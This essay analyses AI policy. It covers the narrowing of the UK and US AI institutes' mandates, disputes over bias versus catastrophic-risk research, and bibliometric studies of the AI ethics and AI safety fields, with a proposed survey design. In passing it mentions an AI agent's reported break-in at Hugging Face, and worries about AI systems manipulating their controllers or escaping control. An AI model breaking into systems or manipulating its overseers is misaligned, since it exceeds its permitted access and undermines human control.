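Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons technology committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

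Kyle said his own department was dealing with those subjects. It ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported ways to reduce bias, and worked on AI assurance, meaning checks that AI systems are safe to adopt. He kept loss of control in the institute's remit, citing the warning in Bengio's international report that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute's remit therefore still covered the safety camp's main subjects but no longer covered one of the ethics camp's.

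The government was inconsistent about how much had changed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle insists that the institute's work "won't change". Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth: "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security". Hogarth's claim doesn't fit the founding mandate, which included bias and discrimination in one of the four test areas, but it is closer to the truth about the tests that staff had published.

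Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that governments must address national security, but UKAuthority reported that he was "deeply concerned" that the new scope explicitly excluded bias. He also wanted someone to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. The AI Now Institute (2025) objected to the government institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now thought the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI, and considered this risky partly because the models can have security flaws.

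Kyle's division of labour depended on his department, which a new prime minister broke up in July 2026. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, while online safety and disinformation went to an enlarged culture department. The government didn't say where the work on bias that Kyle had described would go.

### What the UK institute has studied since

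The institute has continued to study some social effects. Its May 2025 research agenda included "human influence" and "societal resilience" alongside weapons, crime and autonomous systems.

Its largest published study of persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg, Summerfield and colleagues at the institute and several universities. In three experiments with almost 77,000 people in the UK, the researchers tested 19 language models on more than 700 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

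The institute has also looked at emotional dependence. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described a survey in which about a third of UK respondents had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year.

The 2023 plan had grouped persuasion and psychological effects with discrimination, so the change of mandate removed only part of the work on societal impacts. Research on persuasion may have survived because it fits a security mandate. A hostile government could use a persuasive chatbot to influence an election, whereas hiring software can discriminate without an attacker. Persuasion also concerns both camps, since AI ethics researchers worry about people manipulating voters and AI safety researchers worry about AI systems manipulating the people who are supposed to control them.

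These studies also make it hard to argue that bias was excluded because it is difficult to measure. A simple bias test is much cheaper than an experiment with 77,000 people. Suppose a tester gives a model two sets of equivalent CVs, one with women's names and one with men's, and asks it whom to interview. If the true selection rates are 30% and 33%, the tester would need about 3,800 CVs in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a computer could run the test in a day.

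The result would be only a rough guide to what happens in a real company, because employers add their own instructions and data. Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar weakness, because testers can't recruit a representative sample of terrorists. Loss of control is harder to measure than either, but Kyle kept it in the institute's mandate. In 2023 the government had proposed research into better ways to measure "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" on society.

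Ministerial direction best explains the UK change. Kyle announced it and gave security, economic growth and public expectations as his reasons. Three days before his speech, US Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That may have influenced the timing, but the sequence doesn't prove it. Kyle did not say that safety researchers had asked him to drop bias from the institute's work. The earlier choice of tests probably made the decision easier, because the institute had little published work on discrimination to defend.

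More money has not restored the subject to the institute's mandate. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute, which studies effects on jobs and living standards. This meets one of Birtwistle's concerns, but through a separate institute. Growth doesn't help a subject that the mandate leaves out, even though the theory behind the inspectorate example suggested that a growing institute would keep both camps' support more easily.

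### The 2024 dispute over Paul Christiano

The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, whose scientists are known for careful measurement. When the institute launched, the Commerce Department wanted it to help researchers evaluate emerging risks and address known harms.

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano had helped develop a standard method of training chatbots with human feedback and had founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 before its release. According to Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, he was also known for predicting a 50% chance that AI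 development could end in "doom".

The evidence for the threatened resignations is thin. VentureBeat attributed its report of the threats to "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", whom it did not name. It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many employees had threatened to leave, and it quoted no member of staff by name. Later coverage repeated VentureBeat's claim. This evidence suggests that some people close to NIST were unhappy, but it does not show that its scientists revolted as a group.

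The only expert VentureBeat named, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, sympathized with both sides. He thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that Biden's order required. But he understood why people trained in "methodical measurement research" would worry about tests for hypothetical risks. Their reported unease was therefore partly about scientific method, and would also have applied to a badly designed test for discrimination.

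Criticism from Congress is better documented. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee complained that NIST had not announced a competitive process for its planned research grants. VentureBeat reports that they were particularly concerned about a partnership with RAND, a think tank with ties to effective altruism. They objected to how NIST chose partners rather than to how it ranked AI's harms.

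Christiano became head of AI safety in April 2024 and was still at the institute in July 2026. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) also lists Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who writes about the ethics of technology, and Mark Latonero, who had worked on technology and human rights, as members of the leadership team. The safety camp therefore did not get all the senior posts, even if it was trying to take over the institute.

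### A consortium with few public results

NIST also created a consortium in February 2024 to help the institute develop its tests and standards. NIST said it had more than 200 members, including companies, academics and civil society organisations. The AFL-CIO's technology institute was a member, as were Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and METR, which tests what AI agents can do on their own. The consortium also included companies from outside both camps, such as Bank of America and Lockheed Martin.

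The consortium could have been an excellent test of the convergence thesis, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Membership grew to about 280 organisations, but this is weak evidence of an alliance, since an organisation could join to work with the government and have little to do with the other members.

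In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent members a new agreement that dropped earlier references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The ethics and safety camps both lost terms that mattered to them, so the change is hard to explain as a victory for either.

NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026 and gave it six task groups. One covers bias and other limitations of generative AI, and another covers chemical and biological security, so the subjects of both AI ethics and AI safety seem to be back. But ExecutiveGov reports that the bias group will work with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The group's members may therefore spend more time on whether an intelligence analyst can trust a model's answers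 than on whether a landlord's software rejects Black tenants. NIST admits new members first come, first served, which favours organisations with staff free to apply quickly.

### Two new names for the US institute

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The new centre would evaluate American and foreign AI, focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and help resist other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

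| Subject | UK institute, 2023 | UK institute since February 2025 | US centre, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Not a focus | Not named |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Included | Still studied | Only foreign influence through adversaries' AI |
| International AI competition | Not named | Not named | Included |

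People who wanted strong AI rules disagreed about what the change meant. Americans for Responsible Innovation saw continuity. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that keeping the institute's core mission reflected bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The centre kept testing frontier models, so its technical work mostly supports MacKenzie's reading. Its stated aims support Carvao's, because of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March, two concerned the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, and a third was tracking competition with China.

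The word "demonstrable" suggests that the mandate was limited to risks that can be measured. That limit could exclude loss of control, which is hard to demonstrate before it happens, but it is a poor reason to exclude discrimination, which researchers had demonstrated many times. The centre has measured one kind of bias when the administration cared about it. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. Staff could use a similar method, asking questions and scoring the answers, to look for prejudice against job applicants.

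In 2026 it became clearer that the administration directs the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In September President Trump told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

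Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Their account fits an earlier report in The Information. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, that report quoted a White House official on plans to move three senior officials to the White House because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent director in November. A bill in Congress would establish the centre in law, which could make it harder for a president to redirect.

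Neither camp asked for these changes. The safety camp lost public test results and an independent centre, while the ethics camp saw even less chance of getting the centre to work on discrimination. Political direction explains far more of what happened than disagreement between the camps, though that disagreement might have made a broad mandate harder to defend.

Some of the centre's critics work at organisations concerned with civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what government testing was for if AI companies chose their own evaluators. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice wanted officials to explain their decisions publicly. He also worried that treating model safety as a national-security matter would overshadow privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. So both wanted an independent federal tester, even though most of the centre's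 known work concerns weapons and cyberattacks. This is good evidence of agreement on federal testing, but Toh's worry shows that disagreement about the centre's mandate remains.

### Broader mandates elsewhere

Other governments have put bias and catastrophic risk in the same programme. India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. The national programme behind it includes projects to reduce bias, protect privacy, audit algorithms, and make a trained model forget unwanted data. Japan's institute published a guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024 that covers fairness and inclusion as well as security and dangerous misuse.

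Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University. In late 2024 the country's media and technology regulator recruited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural stereotypes in language models, in English and regional languages. A test written only in English by Americans would miss many of these stereotypes.

Such work is another reason to doubt that measurement forces an institute to leave out bias. It doesn't prove that these countries divide their money evenly, and Britain's broad 2023 list is a reason for caution. Their governments may also have different incentives, since a country that imports most of its frontier models has good reason to check how they treat its languages and communities.

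Ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore, Canada and Kenya, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name refers to testing methods and not to any particular harm.

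## What studies of researchers and policy practitioners have measured

Bills, codes and institute mandates show what organisations asked for and what governments decided, but they are poor evidence of whether the people doing policy work came to think differently. Two teams have measured how far apart AI ethics and AI safety are in academic research, and a few others have interviewed people who work in policy or belong to one of the camps.

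### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms in 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety terms, pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and mixed if it fell in between. They then scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers.

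Their main result is about homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means:

homophily = co-author links within a group ÷ all co-author links

An estimated 83.1% of co-authorships in AI ethics and AI safety are between people in the same field. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, the share would be about 50%, because the two groups are about the same size.

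Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between researchers, with co-authors one step apart and a co-author's co-author two steps away. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random. The share was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to a given colleague in ethics. Some of the apparent gap between the fields may reflect ethics researchers working in smaller, more scattered groups.

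In the study that reported the 83.1% figure, the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains joining a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The abstract says that 5% of "papers" carry more than 85% of these bridging connections, but the matching table counts authors. When the safety and ethics labels are randomly shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, whatever they study. *What holds AI safety together?*, a smaller analysis by social science PhD students, covered 200 papers from AI safety alone and also found that a small group of researchers with several affiliations held the network together.

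Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile. After they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of chains passing through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. But losing its best-connected people would damage nearly any research network, and with shuffled labels the share fell by almost the same amount, from 86.4% to 47.5%.

### Half of the regular authors are "mixed"

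For the author network, Roytburg and Miller kept only the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Their own table of labels sits awkwardly beside the picture of two closed communities:

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Few papers combine the two vocabularies, but half of the regular authors have used both, often in separate papers.

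Roytburg and Miller report 83.1% homophily even though half of the authors are mixed. They describe the figure as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, but their definitions rule this out. Safety-only authors have written only safety papers and ethics-only authors only ethics papers, so no paper can have authors from both groups. Leaving out the mixed authors would therefore give 100% homophily.

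The published percentages fit a calculation with just two groups. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% stay within safety, and the figure for ethics is 68.2%. For every link between the fields there are then 0.735 ÷ 0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682 ÷ 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. Overall homophily is

(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%.

Every other row of the table adds up the same way, so Roytburg and Miller almost certainly assigned each author with papers in both fields to one side, presumably the one with more keyword matches. Someone with three safety papers and two ethics papers would then count as a safety researcher.

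Shared papers also push the figure up, because the same paper helps to label both co-authors. Suppose there were no camps, and a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics. Two people write one paper together and one each with somebody else. If the joint paper is about safety, each of them has a 75% chance of a safety label (a coin toss settles ties), so their labels match 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), rather than the 50% expected by chance. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it breaks the link between authors' labels and their papers. The effect is weaker for people who have written many papers.

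The keywords are another problem. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list, while "testing", "validation" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) are on the safety list. An engineer who stops a chatbot from producing insults can count as a safety researcher without holding any view on extinction. In a hand-labelled sample, the keywords found 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but their false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers, but the safety and ethics scores still depend on the keywords.

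These data still show a divide. If authors picked topics at random, about 59% of those with exactly two papers would be mixed, and the share would be higher for those with more. The actual share is 51%, so authors do specialise, but they cross over much more than "over 80%" suggests. Roytburg and Miller kept the same figures in the July 2026 conference proceedings.

### Four ways to treat the other field

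Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what researchers write about the other field, rather than whom they co-author with. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are all the papers from two conferences, one on AI, ethics and society and the other on fairness, accountability and transparency. Safety has no comparable peer-reviewed conference, so its 1,780 papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

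A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement is how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four combinations of high and low scores, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call modes of engagement. The counts leave out 19 papers whose full text they could not get.

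| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

In compartmentalized coexistence, researchers put both sets of concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict. In critical bridging, researchers state their disagreements openly and still work on a shared problem. In radical confrontation, researchers reject the other field's framing or try to discredit it.

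The language model classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the model could only detect that a paper didn't deal with them, not whether this was deliberate. Someone measuring the accuracy of face-recognition software has no particular reason to discuss runaway AI, and would probably leave it out even if the two camps got along well. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field.

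Open conflict between AI ethics and AI safety is nearly absent from the research literature. Only 32 papers are confrontational, and 26 of those are from ethics. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side's framing, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that existing systems often lack.

This is the reverse of the pattern in California, where support across the divide came from groups closer to the ethics camp. The two findings are about different people, since academics wrote the confrontational papers while unions and consumer groups provided most of the support across the divide in Sacramento. Their incentives may also differ, because an academic can build a career on criticism while a lobbyist needs votes. What ethics researchers publish is not a reliable guide to how an ethics organisation will treat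 a safety bill.

### Where the two fields meet in print

Ethics and safety researchers engage with each other most often over values, which should be the hardest kind of question to settle according to the advocacy coalition framework. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Some researchers use a safety technique to build particular values into a model, while others doubt that anyone can combine many people's conflicting values into a single target. None of the 91 bridging or confrontational papers is about making models robust against errors and attacks, a subject that appears in a fifth of the disengaged papers.

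Both camps have supported audits in policy, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers give them uneven attention. Public oversight, which includes audits and incident reports, comes up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety, one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics, and seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers.

Ethics researchers have produced a large literature on audits, so this finding suggests only that they seldom write about audits as a project to share with safety researchers. The numbers are small, though, and when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined the three rarer modes, the fields did not differ significantly on this theme or any other.

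The 163 papers in the rarer modes seldom rejected particular risks or remedies outright. A second language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded 1,254 instances of a paper addressing a risk or remedy. The paper endorsed it in 71% of them, accepted it with conditions in 26%, and contested it in 1.4%. This is consistent with the idea that people can agree on particulars while arguing about the larger picture. But a high rate of endorsement would be expected anyway, because researchers usually write about remedies they like. A better test would be to ask researchers from both fields about the same list of remedies.

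### How far to trust the language model

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the first model's scores against their own on 272 papers. These were all 172 papers that the model had initially placed in one of the rarer modes, plus 100 chosen at random from the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre.

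The judges then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed, and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures don't independently confirm the model's scores, because the judges had seen the answers they were checking. The model may have persuaded them because it was right or because its explanations were fluent. Having two people score the papers without seeing the model's reasons would have settled which it was.

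A sample of 100 is also too small to show how many papers the model missed. Even if the sample had contained no mistakes, the true error rate could be about 3%. That would be roughly 100 of the disengaged papers, and the three other modes together contain only 163. The finding that most papers ignore the other field would still hold with that many errors, but the counts of 59 and 32 might not. The result about public oversight depends on the second model's coding of themes, which nobody independently checked.

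The two studies also classify people differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count a safety researcher who publishes at an ethics conference as ethics, while Roytburg and Miller might count the same person as safety or mixed. Both teams had to sort people into two camps before they could measure a divide, and those who reject the two-camp picture would object to that step.

Neither team sampled policy staff. A few legislative aides and institute employees may be among the authors, but the data don't identify them. The studies can give a baseline for how separate the research fields were up to 2025, but they can't show whether people grow closer once they draft rules.

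### Interviews with policy staff

In *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles*, Weichert, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied a group closer to the people who do everyday AI policy work. They interviewed 15 scientists and engineers who had moved into policy-related jobs in US public bodies and non-profits. They recruited most participants through former holders of a National Academies policy fellowship and asked for introductions to others.

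The paper analyses interviewees' answers to one question about whether they knew of efforts to ensure that people develop and use AI ethically, and who was behind those efforts. Nine of the 15 mentioned a policy document or proposal specific enough to identify. Together they named 21, but one person named ten of these, and 14 came up only once. The most often mentioned were the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, with five mentions, and the NIST framework and the EU AI Act, with four each. Only one interviewee described a particular bill in Congress, which concerned AI and the launch of nuclear weapons.

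The convergence thesis assumes that policy work gives people a common set of practical problems, but these 15 people read few of the same things. One of them described a "big divide" between defence agencies and other parts of the government, not one between ethics and safety. People's daily work may depend more on their employer than on whether they belong to the ethics or safety camp.

The interviews offer little more evidence on this question. The interviewers did not ask participants which harms they would prioritise, or whether their views had changed since they took the job. All the interviews took place before October 2023, so they predate Biden's executive order and the first government AI institutes. The participants were former fellows of one programme and people they know, not a cross-section of policy staff. Weichert and colleagues call the study exploratory. They did ask about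 career paths in the wider project, so interviewing the same people again might be useful.

### Interviews and fieldwork on each camp

Other researchers have studied one camp at a time. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examined how the safety camp recruits people and produces knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true.

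In their account, a student may join a reading group, pick up the camp's ideas from its forums, and take a job based on its career advice. Members end up in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the camp a continuing voice in public debate. People who enter policy jobs this way already have priorities and friends who share them, which is a reason to expect them to keep those priorities in the job.

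Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw signs of the AI safety community's political relevance in the risk section of a Senate working group's plan for AI policy, but questioned how far the community's influence went. The PhD students who mapped the 200 safety papers found less unity than Ahmed and colleagues did. To them the field looked like a "trading zone" between institutions from different sectors. Both descriptions could be accurate, since people who share ideas may still rarely write papers together.

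*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewers asked how an AI catastrophe might happen, what research could prevent it, and what mistakes the safety community had made. They told people to give their own views rather than defer to others, a useful precaution in a close-knit community. But they changed the questions during the study, so early and late answers are not strictly comparable.

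On the ethics side, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 researchers, developers, open-source contributors and activists about what makes ethics work count as legitimate for *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*. He found that some ethics work had gained legitimacy by relying on automation and numbers. This suggests another way agreement on tools could arise. An ethics researcher who joins a testing institute may propose a measurable test because colleagues respect measurements, and still think the test will miss the most important harms.

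Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that there is little research on the ethics community itself, and that work on the safety community is only partial. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left studying the ethics camp to others. So there is no pair of studies in which the same interviewer asked both camps the same questions.

The larger gap is in evidence about whether policy work changes people's views. None of these studies followed people from research into government or measured how policy staff from both camps would choose between harms under a fixed budget. The overlap among signatories of coalition letters does not fill this gap, because it records the positions of organisations, which can change when a new director is hired even if nobody changes their mind.

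### The selection problem

Even if a survey found policy staff less divided than academics, it would not show that policy work was the cause. Policy jobs may attract people who already dislike the dispute. Employers may also prefer to hire them, because an official who needs several departments to approve a text has to work with people on both sides.

The numbers below are invented. The example starts with 1,000 researchers, half combative and half pragmatic, and nobody ever changes type. Pragmatic researchers are four times as likely as combative ones to take a policy job, and combative researchers who take one are more likely to leave it.

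| | Combative | Pragmatic | Pragmatic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Those who take policy jobs | 25 | 100 | 80% |
| Those still there two years later | 10 | 90 | 90% |

A survey would find policy staff far more pragmatic than researchers, and long-serving staff more pragmatic than new ones. The second difference would not prove that the job changes people, because the combative staff would already have left.

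Selection can also work in the opposite direction. If a camp's career programmes place its most committed members in government, policy staff could start out more divided than academics. Even if the work then brought them closer together, a survey could still find them further apart than academics. A survey taken at one point in time could therefore mislead either side of this argument.

### A study that could separate selection from change

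Policy fellowships are a good place to survey the same people before and after they take policy jobs, because they apply months before they begin. Researchers could survey all the applicants, including those who don't get a place, and repeat the survey one, two and five years later. They would have to keep following the people who quit.

The questions should force choices. Nearly everyone will say that both discrimination and catastrophe matter. It is more revealing to ask an applicant to divide 20 inspectors between hiring software and frontier models. Other questions could cover the remaining levels of agreement:

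- whether the applicant would support an audit clause once its text says which harms it covers
- how likely the applicant thinks it is that people will lose control of AI within ten years
- whether the applicant would publicly back a bill that helps only the other camp

The first survey has to ask about priorities so that each respondent can be assigned to the ethics or safety camp, and those assignments should then stay fixed. Otherwise, people who changed their minds would switch groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal the change.

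The unsuccessful applicants are there because opinions change for everyone. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, many people may have become more worried about control, whatever their jobs. The estimate of what the job itself does is

effect = change in the gap among people who took policy jobs − change in the gap among people who did not.

Suppose the safety-minded applicants would at first assign 14 of the 20 inspectors to frontier models and the ethics-minded applicants would assign 6, a gap of 8. Two years later, the gap is 5 among those in policy jobs and 7 among the rest. It shrank by 3 in the first group and by 1 in the second, so the job narrowed it by 2.

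Successful and unsuccessful applicants may still differ, since a selection panel could favour people who are already open to persuasion. A lottery among equally qualified applicants would solve this problem. If a programme won't agree to a lottery, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. Or they could ask the programme to assign fellows at random to offices that draft rules or offices that don't. That design would test the effect of drafting rules, which is closer to the thesis than the effect of government work in general.

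If individual answers typically change by about 4 inspectors between surveys (again an invented figure), the study would need about 500 people, before any drop out, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2. That is about 125 in each of four groups: people from each camp, with and without policy jobs. One fellowship programme is unlikely to supply that many, so several would have to take part over several years.

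An easier study could use existing publications. Researchers could find people in Roytburg and Miller's data who later joined a government and check whether their papers then mixed ethics and safety more. The present keywords would produce a false result, because "AI regulation" is on the ethics list. A safety researcher who took a government job and began writing about law would seem to move towards ethics even if their priorities had not changed. The researchers would therefore need to read the papers and record which harms each paper puts first.

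Interviews would help explain whatever the surveys found. Officials often have to defend their employer's position, so a changed answer might reflect loyalty, fear for a job, or a real change of mind. Anonymity would make it easier to tell which. Interviewers could also ask what changed people's views, since an official who now worries about discrimination may have learned about it from a colleague, a complaint she received, or a newspaper.
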